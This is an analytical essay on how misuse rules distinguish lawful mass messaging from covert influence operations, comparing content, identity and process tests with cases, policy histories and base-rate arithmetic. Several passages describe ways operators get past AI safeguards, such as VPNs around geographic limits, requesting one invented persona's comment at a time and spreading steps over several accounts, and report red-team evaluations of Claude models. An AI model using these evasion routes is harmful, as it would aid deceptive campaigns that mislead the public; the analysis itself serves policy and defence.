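# Content, identity or process: how misuse rules can tell mass automation from influence operations

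## The problem and the three kinds of test

Misuse rules set out what AI companies, social media platforms and lawmakers forbid people to do with a service or technology. These rules are hard to write for bulk messaging. Election campaigns, charities, companies and governments all use software to write and send messages to millions of people, and most of this is lawful and ordinary, but covert influence operations use the same software to do the same. An *influence operation* is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics that hides who is behind it. *Mass automation* is the use of software, including AI, to produce or send messages in large numbers, whatever the purpose. Nearly everyone agrees that rules should stop influence operations and leave other mass automation alone. They disagree about whether to judge a case by what a message contains, who sends it, or how the sender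 runs the activity.

Resistbot, which an American nonprofit operates, turns a text message into a letter to the sender's own members of Congress. Some people who saw it advertised on social media in 2020 doubted that it was real, but Snopes confirmed that it was in *Does Texting 'RBG' to 50409 Send a Letter to Your Senators?* Resistbot Action Fund reports in *Keep Resistbot Operating* that the service has delivered more than 40 million letters to Congress since 2017. Since July 2023, a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been able to draft the letter from a news link or bill number and a sentence or two about the user's position, as Resistbot explains in *Introducing the AI Writer* (2023).

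The operators of a network that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" also wanted short political texts. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write English comments in which ordinary Americans complained that AI data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. Accounts on X, most of them probably fake, posted the comments with links to genuine news stories about power prices. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. It banned the accounts and found little sign that real users had engaged with the posts.

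The two cases differ in that a real constituent chose to send each Resistbot letter and signed it, while the American commenters in the Chinese network were *personas*, invented people under whose names an operator posts. Volume and automation do not separate them. Resistbot has sent tens of millions of letters and hardly anyone noticed the network's comments, so a volume test would, if anything, pick out the wrong case, and both relied on the same company's models. Subject does not separate them either. In the same month, Food & Water Watch organised a letter from more than 520 organisations asking Congress to halt new large data centres altogether, which goes well beyond complaining about bills (*500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

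Other campaigns are harder to classify. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by GovTech, examined more than 20,000 public comments against a Southern California plan to phase out gas appliances. All of them came through CiviClick, a firm that advertises AI-powered grassroots advocacy. CiviClick's founder told Canary Media that the firm had not used its AI tools on that campaign. In the Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on similar emails from another firm's campaign told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. Both campaigns are suspected of *astroturfing*, which means making a centrally run campaign look like independent grassroots support. For that charge, whether the named residents agreed to send the emails matters more than whether a machine wrote them, and nobody can tell from reading an email whether its named sender agreed.

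### What each test looks at

A *content test* is a rule or classifier whose result depends on the text, image or request itself. An *identity test* depends on who the user is, where they are or whom they work for. Its strictest form is the *know-your-customer check*, in which a company verifies a customer's identity, often with an official document. A *process test* depends on how the activity is run, above all whether it is coordinated in secret and whether its source is disclosed.

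Data Center Bandwagon faced something like all three tests. The content test worked when the same operators asked ChatGPT for comments insulting a Chinese dissident, Li Ying, and the model refused to write personal attacks on him. But the comments about electricity bills read like any resident's complaint and went through. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, which is a crude identity test, and the operators got round it with VPNs, which mask a user's location. The process evidence was much richer, because the operators had uploaded work reports about building credible "daily life" personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

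Identity tests and disclosure rules both concern who the sender is, but only an identity test uses that to decide whether the sender may proceed. A disclosure rule allows anyone to proceed, including a foreign government, provided that the audience is told truthfully who the sender is.

### Where the division comes from

The usual source for the three-way split is Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), a short working paper for a transatlantic group on content moderation. François separated manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. She observed that the American public debate was mostly about actors (who is a Russian troll?), while the technology industry had invested in policing behaviour and governments worried about content. By behaviour she meant the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as bot armies, paid engagement and troll farms.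 Her behaviour category is close to a process test, but it includes automation as such, and her actor category already includes concealing who is in charge.

Her explanation for the governments' preference is that any user can see a post and form an opinion of it, while outsiders can rarely trace a message to its author or see a pattern across a whole campaign. One of her examples shows the order in which the evidence tends to emerge. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts reported toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon worked out that the accident was a hoax. The coordination among the accounts came to light later, and platforms and the US government took some years longer to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg, had run them.

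François wrote that "each dimension matters", without ranking the three, and that regulators exaggerated the role of content. The Annenberg Public Policy Center went further when it announced the series, describing the paper as advice to focus on actors and behaviour rather than content. Facebook was already making this distinction. When it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had acted on their behaviour, not on what they posted, although later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs among the posts. Its rule banned *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, meaning groups of accounts that work together and mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Meta's definition, which *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reproduces, requires that fake accounts be "central to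 the operation".

Others soon added letters. In Brookings' *Adding a 'D' to the ABC disinformation framework* (April 2020), Alexandre Alaphilippe of the EU DisinfoLab, a research group, argued for adding D for distribution, because a platform's design shapes who sees what. His example was a French white supremacist group whose pages gained nearly half a million followers with help from Facebook's recommendations. A few months later Pamment (2020), in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation*, used D for degree, meaning how far the material travels and to whom, and added E for effect, the harm done. The result is usually called ABCDE, with some confusion over what D stands for. The additions help an investigator decide how much a case matters, but they help much less in deciding whether to permit something, particularly for an AI company, which receives the request before anyone has posted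 anything and so has no distribution or effect to examine.

The scheme is still used in practice. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes its case under the headings "Actor" and "Behavior". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses "Completions", the text that the model produced, in place of François's "content". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) ends with a rating of how far the campaign spread.

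These writers define influence operations differently, and the definition partly determines which test fits. Pamment requires deceptive means and "the objectives of an adversary", which makes identity part of the concept. He says truthful information can serve such an operation, for instance through a well-timed leak or words taken out of context, so a test for falsehood would miss some of the operations he describes. OpenAI's 2026 definition depends on whether those responsible hide their true identity or intentions. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has the broadest definition, "organized attempts to achieve a specific effect among a target audience", which would cover Resistbot and most advertising.

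### What platforms wrote into their rules

Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021) used ABCDE to analyse the public rules of 13 services, from Facebook and YouTube to Signal and Gab, which it split into 154 policies. Behaviour was the most common focus, closely followed by content; actors, distribution and effects appeared less often. Only 47 policies, or 30 percent, addressed a single element, and about half addressed two. YouTube's policy on spam and scams covered four by addressing repetitive posting, manipulated media, abusive live streams and the suppression of voting.

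They suggested that behaviour and content dominate because platforms can observe them. An encrypted service that cannot read messages can still use metadata and user reports, but a user's real name or membership of a terrorist group may stay hidden. If they are right, the count reflects what is easy to enforce as much as any view of what makes a campaign wrong.

The figures describe written rules as of February 2021 and are now dated. Eight of the 13 platforms had changed theirs in the preceding five months. One main coder sorted the policies, and the researchers acknowledged that others might have sorted them differently. The "behaviour" category included harassment, spam and hacking, so its high count does not mean that many platforms had rules against secret coordination.

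### A classification with covertness added

The most developed successor to the ABC paper is *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of detection methods. It replaces "disinformation" with *strategic misrepresentation* and sets out four questions about a campaign. Is there content that shows no honest effort to rest on evidence? Are there accounts whose behaviour does not fit an independent human user? Do accounts coordinate in a way that chance or a shared reaction to the news would not explain? Does the campaign lack the disclosure that would let users put all this in context? As used here, "process test" covers both the third question, about process, and the fourth, about covertness.

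Yes-or-no answers give fourteen workable combinations, and the survey attaches to each a judgement of how likely it is to be strategic misrepresentation:

| Distortion present | If disclosed | If covert |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Actors only | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Process only | Unlikely | Likely |
| Content and actors | Unlikely | Likely |
| Content and process | Unlikely | Likely |
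| Actors and process | Unlikely | Likely |
| All three | Unlikely | Definitely |

The rating in the disclosed column is the same in every row. That column covers social bots that openly amplify sound public health information and a security agency that announces a manipulation experiment in advance. In the covert column, coordination alone is rated "likely", while bad content alone or fake accounts alone are rated "possibly", and Malkamäki and colleagues confirm that they give process the most weight. Their only "definitely" is for astroturfing with shoddy content and bots. Under the same table, a covert network of personas that sticks to accurate claims would be rated "likely", and Data Center Bandwagon probably belongs in that category.

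These labels are the judgements of eleven researchers, not measured frequencies, and the survey does not specify how much distortion counts as a yes. It also accepts that people under totalitarian regimes may have to hide their identities, and treats this as legitimate as long as they do not pretend to be somebody else. The whole table depends on covertness, but this is the only dimension for which the survey reviews no detection techniques, because assessing it is a matter of interpretation. Software can look for odd text, odd accounts and oddly synchronised activity, but a person then has to find out whether the source was hidden.

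### Rare targets and false alarms

Influence operations make up a tiny share of the activity on a large platform, which limits every kind of test. The *base rate* is the share of all accounts or messages that belong to influence operations. The *detection rate* is the share of those that a test flags. A *false positive* is a legitimate user or message that the test flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of all legitimate users or messages that it flags. *Precision* is the share of all flagged cases that are violations.

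Take a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to influence operations, a base rate of 0.1 percent. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 of the 1,000 operation accounts. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 accounts. Of 10,890 flags, 900 are right, so precision is about 8 percent, and the platform has flagged eleven legitimate users for every account it was looking for. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, gives the general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

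precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to deepfake fraud and varies the base rate. Precision rises to 47.6 percent when one interaction in 100 is an attack and drops to 0.9 percent when one in 10,000 is. Because the detector is the same in both cases, a vendor's accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

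In the example, reducing false positives would improve precision far more than detecting more true cases. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 8 to 9 percent, while cutting false positives to a tenth would raise it to 47 percent. At a given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1 percent this ratio must reach 99 before half the flags are correct. At 0.1 percent the same calculation gives 999, compared with 90 for the test in the example.

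Even a 1 percent false-positive rate is optimistic. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested three classifiers on 730 accounts. The one using content features wrongly flagged 13 percent of genuine accounts and missed 32 percent of bots. The one using behaviour wrongly flagged 3.4 percent and missed 12 percent, and the one combining the two wrongly flagged 2.2 percent and missed 10 percent. On the imaginary platform above, these rates would give a precision of roughly 0.5, 2.5 and 4 percent respectively. The figures only indicate the scale of the problem, because bots are not the same thing as influence operations and a platform could set a stricter threshold and accept more misses.

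Real base rates are mostly unknown. According to SCMP's *TikTok shuts down 'covert influence networks' targeting Philippines midterm elections*, TikTok removed more than a million fake or spam accounts around that vote and reported three covert influence networks. A network may contain many accounts, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but spam appears to make up most of what a search for fake accounts finds.

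How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an account is flagged. Automatically banning all 10,890 accounts on the list would be indefensible, but the list is a reasonable day's output for software that supports a team of investigators, who would otherwise have to review a million.

Process tests have a version of this problem that changing the threshold can't fix. Coordination-detection software typically links accounts that act alike, then extracts the tightest clusters. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, point out that such methods return a cluster for any input, even when every account acts independently. They compared coordination in 26 labelled operations with four models of what chance alone would produce, and most types of coordination appeared more or less detectable depending on the model. For nearly every type,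 they could extract a significantly dense group whether or not it matched the real operation.

They also derived a minimum level of coordination below which no method can reliably detect a group. Each pair of accounts gets a score for how closely in time the two act, which averages 1 for independent accounts and more for coordinating ones. The smaller the group, the larger the excess over 1 must be. Below the minimum, the chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 0.34 for any method, however much computing power it has. By their formula, a group of 1,000 accounts hidden among a million needs an average excess of about 0.12, and a group of ten needs about 1.6, roughly thirteen times as much.

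## The case for judging content

The main attraction of judging content is that it can be done on a single request, even from an account opened that morning, whereas finding coordination requires many accounts with enough activity to compare. This is especially useful to an AI company, which can decline to write a post that a platform could only remove afterwards. When the operators of Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, its refusal did not depend on anyone knowing who they were.

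Supporters of content tests also like that these tests require no proof of identity and apply the same rule to a senator's staff, a student and an anonymous dissident. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models governs how people use the products and does not exclude any industry as such. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help article, likewise covers all users, "not only official campaigns or registered advocacy organizations". OpenAI used to vet developers in advance, but according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022. Two weeks later it replaced the registration of applications with automated and manual monitoring for violations.

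Outsiders can also check content rules more easily than identity rules. Anyone can send a model the same request and see whether it refuses. Anthropic released some of its automated election tests in June 2024 so that others could use them. When a company concludes that an account belongs to a foreign agency, the evidence usually includes login records and other data that outsiders never see.

### From written rule to refusal

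A content safeguard at an AI company starts with a written policy, which has to be specific enough for two reviewers to agree on most cases. A ban on false information about voting procedures meets that standard better than a ban on harming democracy. Anthropic then works with subject-matter experts to examine how its models handle a topic, a step it calls Policy Vulnerability Testing. It turns the findings into automated tests and reruns them after each fix to see whether the fix worked.

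Developers then train the model by rewarding answers that fit the policy, until it declines most prohibited requests without any outside filter. The trained model can consider a whole conversation and help with part of a request, for instance by explaining a ballot measure while declining to invent a voter who supports it. Anthropic also gives its models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions included in every conversation on its consumer app.

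Classifiers are separate programs that score a text by how much it resembles known violations. A classifier on requests can stop a conversation before the model answers. A classifier on outputs can catch a text that breaks the rules even when the request looked harmless, such as one to continue a story or translate a paragraph. Because a classifier does not take part in the conversation, it can still block violations after a user has persuaded the model to ignore its training.

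A score has to become a decision, and for that the company sets a threshold. Suppose that the score is an accurate probability *p* that a request breaks the rules, that letting a violation through does harm *v*, and that stopping a legitimate user does harm *c*. Stopping the request is then the better choice when *p* × *v* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *v*)

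If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrongly stopped request, the threshold is 0.1. For a permanent ban, a mistake may instead be nine times as bad as a miss, which makes the threshold 0.9. One classifier can therefore be used with a low threshold for sending cases to a reviewer and a high one for closing accounts. Under Anthropic's policy, responses range from a warning through limits on use to termination, and triggering an automatic block is not in itself a violation. The policy became stricter in one respect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation and now reserves it when it suspects one.

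People handle cases the software cannot settle. Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse, and OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions. Violations are rare in this setting too. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent, or roughly five conversations, broke Anthropic's election rules. Anthropic reported a similar pattern for the 2024 presidential election, when under 1 percent of conversations touched on elections and few of those were violations.

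The imaginary test from the previous section catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. With violations this rare, about one flag in 550 would be right if the test screened every conversation. If a first filter passed on only the conversations about elections, where violations are far more common, about one flag in four would be right. This is a good reason to sort by topic before looking for abuse. But the advantage shrinks when legitimate interest rises. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If violations had stayed at 0.002 percent of all conversations, about one flag in 29 would have been right with the same filter and test.

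Anthropic reported after the vote that misuse had remained rare, but its figures can include only violations that a person or system could recognise in a conversation. An operator who asked Claude to write an ordinary complaint about electricity prices would probably have been counted as a legitimate user.

### Anthropic's tests of April 2026

The best published measurements of such a safeguard on political requests are in Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first test used 600 single prompts that Anthropic modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material or civic engagement resources. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately, declining harmful requests and helping with legitimate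 ones, 100 percent of the time. Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or about one mistake in 600.

Because the test includes legitimate requests, a model that refused everything or helped with everything would score 50 percent. These scores therefore show that both models can tell a plainly harmful election request from a plainly legitimate one.

Anthropic's other test simulated influence operations through multi-turn conversations rather than single prompts. The conversations followed the step-by-step tactics of a real operator, involving fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent.

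These conversations are harder because no single message has to look like a violation. An operator can begin with a harmless request, such as a summary of local complaints about a power plant, then ask for it in the voice of a pensioner, then for six more voices. The model has to work out the purpose from the whole sequence, and it may already have helped with the early steps by the time the purpose becomes clear. Longer conversations also give the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that handled each turn correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete ten turns without a mistake only about 90 percent of the time.

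A failure rate of 6 percent also helps a persistent operator more than a casual user. If each failure meant that the model helped, and if attempts were independent, an operator who tried 20 times would have about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.7 and about an 88 percent chance against Sonnet 4.6. Real attempts would not be independent, because classifiers and investigators can notice repeated tries from one account. Anthropic says this is one reason it runs additional monitoring on its released models. Operators can respond by spreading the steps over several accounts, so that no single conversation contains the whole plan.

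Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, only Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks. The company judged that even these two would need substantial human direction. The comparison suggests that refusals stopped the models more than a lack of skill did. It also points to an advantage of content tests that may grow, which is that an operator who delegates a whole campaign to a model has to tell it the plan, including the parts that a reader of the finished posts would never see.

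Anthropic wrote and scored all of these tests itself. The tests also leave out the case that critics of content tests care most about, where an honest campaigner and a covert one send the same request.

### Finding operations from their posts

Social media platforms and outside researchers have less evidence than an AI company because they see only the finished post. In *Content-based features predict social media influence operations* (2020), Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues examined how well a post's content alone can reveal an influence operation. They used posts from Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns that were already known. The collection covered 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts from late 2015 to 2019, according to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*.

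For each campaign, the researchers trained a new classifier every month to separate its posts from those of randomly chosen American users, both general and politically engaged. The classifiers used features that a person can understand, such as a post's length, its timing, whether it linked to a news site, and how it related to other material circulating at the time. They performed well on five prediction tasks across periods, countries and platforms. The researchers think this is because operators produce posts on an industrial scale, which leaves a recognisable signal from month to month, even when the accounts change.

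The study is the strongest evidence that content can expose an operation after publication, but its method has limits. The researchers cautioned that it needs examples from a recently identified campaign, according to Princeton SPIA (2020), the public policy school where Shapiro teaches. Those examples mostly come from platforms' investigations of who ran the accounts and how, so the content test depends on other tests to get started. The combination of features that reveals an operation also changes over time and between campaigns. In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, Alizadeh, Buntain and Shapiro conceded that they had found no stable set of characteristics that would detect every campaign, although troll content almost always differed from ordinary content in some detectable way.

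The comparison group matters too, because randomly chosen users mostly write their own posts at their own pace. A trade union or a party also writes messages centrally and publishes them in bulk, so a signal of mass production might flag its campaign as readily as a covert one. Alizadeh and colleagues showed that content can distinguish influence operations from individual users, which is easier than distinguishing such operations from honest mass automation.

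Another group of researchers tried to build content clues that would carry over to operations nobody has seen yet. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* does this for links to websites. Its measure for each site is

γ = (the site's share of all links in known operations) / (its share of all links in ordinary posts)

*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* scores each site by dividing its share of an operation's links by its share of everyone else's, so a site with 2 percent of the operation's links and 0.1 percent of everyone else's scores 20. It discards every site that scores above a set maximum, because a site that only one operation promotes doesn't help detect the next one. The remaining sites are weaker evidence about any known campaign but more likely to help detect a new one.

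All of Alizadeh and colleagues' data predate ChatGPT. A language model can reword one message thousands of times at almost no cost, varying its length and style, so the regularities that came from people copying and pasting are now easy to remove. Some later work has moved away from text for this reason. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, for example, detects state-sponsored trolls from their behaviour. Software for detecting AI-written text is a poor substitute because it makes many mistakes and honest campaigns use AI as well.

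### The same words from different senders

The main objection to content tests is that the same text can be honest or deceptive, depending on who sends it and how. A test based only on the text must give the same result for a resident's complaint about electricity bills and an operator's copy of it under an invented name. Its detection rate on such messages therefore equals its false-positive rate, and the precision formula from the previous section reduces to the base rate. If one in a thousand such complaints comes from an operation, one in a thousand flags will be correct, the same as flagging messages at random. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

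The objection is weaker against an AI company than against a platform, because a request often contains more information than the finished post. Somebody who asks for 50 complaints from 50 different Americans reveals the deception in the request. Operators can easily avoid this by asking for one complaint at a time and leaving out the reason, so a refusal rule catches careless operators and makes more work for careful ones. The rule is still worth having because many operators are careless. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon, for example, uploaded their own work reports.

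Defenders of content tests can also argue that if software cannot distinguish honest campaigning from covert campaigning, a company can refuse to write any campaign material. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this.

### The rise and narrowing of campaign bans

Anthropic prohibited political campaigning and lobbying from early on, and spelled out the ban most fully in 2024. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced clearer definitions, and its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, banned using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also banned using Claude to ask for votes or donations or to contact officials about legislation. The policy would have prohibited both a Resistbot letter and a Chinese network's fake comments.

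In August 2025 Anthropic announced a narrower rule. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) defended the old rule as appropriate when the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, but reported users' complaints that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 the policy prohibited only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters. The ban on targeting covered "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo found that this line no longer appears in the version in force since 12 November 2026.

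The current version has a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains it by citing recent cases in which state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread over four sections. Under the new section, users may not create fake personas or outlets to mislead people about a message's origin or about "how widely a view is held". They also may not hide who is sponsoring content meant to influence the public or officials, pass material through supposedly independent sites to disguise its common source, or build tools for others to do these things. A separate section on democratic processes prohibits false political information and automated mass messages to voters or officials that "conceal their artificial origin".

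Apart from the ban on false information, these are mostly process rules. They concern concealment, and a reader cannot tell from the text of an opinion article whether its author has hidden a sponsor. Anthropic still enforces them first by training its models to refuse and by running classifiers over conversations. Both methods judge content, although the rules are no longer mainly about content.

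OpenAI has gone back and forth on the subject. In February 2021 its changelog clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts on any topic. By the spring of 2023 the company banned campaigning and lobbying, as Futurism's *This is what it took?* reported, and was working on a classifier to flag such use. Later that year Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". The company then reworded its rule to forbid "generating high volumes of campaign materials", according to a post on its developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. Earlier versions had given fundraising emails as an example of a prohibited use. In January 2024 OpenAI tightened the rule for developers, barring them from building applications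 for campaigning or lobbying "until we know more", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*.

Since at least October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* have prohibited using its services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". The version in force since 20 November 2026 keeps that wording. A help article, published by June 2026, defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Staff may use ChatGPT for internal memos, data analysis, slogans and speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it for campaign emails, posts or robocalls, for chatbots that talk to voters, or for deciding which voter should get which message. Individualised messages are prohibited even if a human reviews each one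 before it is sent. OpenAI says it set these limits to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

The article does not define lobbying, so the position of a service like Resistbot is unclear. Resistbot uses OpenAI's technology to draft letters to Congress about bills, and such letters are lobbying in the everyday sense.

Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) found the election statements of OpenAI and Anthropic notable for their similarities. Their usage rules differ a good deal on honest campaigning. On a plain reading, the rules have these results for four requests:

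| Request | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate to deliver | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Signed emails asking thousands of voters for support | Prohibited | Allowed unless they conceal their artificial origin | Prohibited |
| Choosing which voters get which campaign message | Prohibited as campaigning | No specific ban | Prohibited |
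| Comments by invented local residents | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

OpenAI's rule is much easier to enforce from content than Anthropic's, because a request for thousands of campaign emails clearly breaks it. But OpenAI also turns away candidates who sign their messages and hide nothing. Anthropic accepts those candidates, so it has to find out whether the sender is hiding something, which may not be clear from the request. Neither rule makes it easier to spot an operator who asks for one invented resident's comment at a time.

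## The case for checking who is acting

A content test has little evidence to use against an operator who requests one invented comment at a time, but the operator still needs an account to make the requests and usually many more to post the comments. Identity tests apply to those accounts. After OpenAI banned the operators of Data Center Bandwagon, a new email address might have been enough for them to regain access. If every account had required a passport, and each passport could open only one account, they would have had to find another willing person after every ban.

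The idea has a basis in computer science. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, showed that when members of a network know each other only through messages, one member can always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities. The only exceptions rest on unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources. Likes, follower counts and comment totals are open to the same attack, because they are meaningful only if there is roughly one person behind each account.

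Identity checks also make fake accounts more expensive. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers run, tracks what vendors charge to get a fake account past a platform's phone check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was about $4.93 with a Japanese number, $0.26 with an American one and $0.10 with a British one. This is probably partly because Japan requires identification to get a mobile number and Britain does not. A thousand accounts would cost about $4,930 with Japanese numbers and $260 with American ones, a difference that would matter to a hobbyist but not to a government.

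Knowing who is acting also lets regulators fine or sue that person, which may deter some people. It also lets a company permit people it has vetted to do work that it refuses to strangers.

### Four kinds of identity test

A *legal identity* test establishes a person's name. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software checks the document for signs of tampering. The software then converts the face in each picture into a template, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry, and compares the two. If the company keeps a record, it can refuse the same document next time. The test shows that a particular person was present when the account was verified, but not who uses the account later.

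*Location and ownership* tests check which jurisdiction a customer is tied to. A company can look at the internet address a user connects from, the country of a phone number or payment card, or the nationality on a passport. Internet addresses are the weakest evidence, since a VPN changes them. A company can also check who owns the customer. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China.

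A nationality rule is hard to apply without checking documents. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, the company had no immediate way to verify who its users were. Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

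With *organisational registration*, a company or charity gives its legal name, address and tax or registration number, and someone proves they are authorised to act for it. This suits mass automation, because most honest bulk senders are organisations that already appear in public registers. But registration identifies only the customer, not the customer's clients. A contractor like the one probably behind Data Center Bandwagon could register truthfully without mentioning the governments that pay it.

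A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person with only one credential from that issuer, and reveals nothing else. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and has not applied before. In one common design, it then certifies a secret number *s* on the applicant's phone without learning the number. When the holder joins a website *d*, the phone computes

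pseudonym = *F*(*s*, *d*)

where *F* is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the website that the issuer certified the number behind the pseudonym without showing which number it was. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one website, so a second account is impossible and a ban lasts. Another website has a different *d* and sees a different pseudonym. The two cannot link the accounts by comparing records, and neither can the issuer.

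Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one powerful one, so a person might hold several credentials and be limited to a few accounts instead of one. Holders could also sell or lend a credential or let software use it, and they discuss expiry dates and repeat checks as partial remedies. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already issues credentials of this kind after scanning people's irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting the scans there.

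### What AI companies check

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says it may ask when someone wants to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Users need a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking firm, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic may still close a verified user's account, for instance for repeated violations or for signing up from an unsupported location. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* reports that some users feared Anthropic would use the data for other purposes, which Anthropic denies.

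A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 formally describes the checks. It applies to consumer accounts but not to business plans or the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. It therefore does not cover an influence contractor that pays for a business account. A spokesperson said the requirement concerned a "small subset" of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and who could appeal by proving their identity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) gives the same account. The help article allows checks on more occasions than that.

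OpenAI introduced its checks a year earlier, for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API, the interface that developers build on. As Singh reported in Business Standard, a representative had to show a government document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore have verified about four organisations a year. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each individual to one account or organisation and warns that attempts to verify more may lead to blocked access. Some products also require business verification, which may include checks against company or tax records. Advertisers need only the business check. Applicants who fail keep whatever access they already had, so the check closes off new features without removing a suspicious user from the old ones. Separately, the company sometimes asks ordinary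 users for a document to confirm that they are eligible for its services, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

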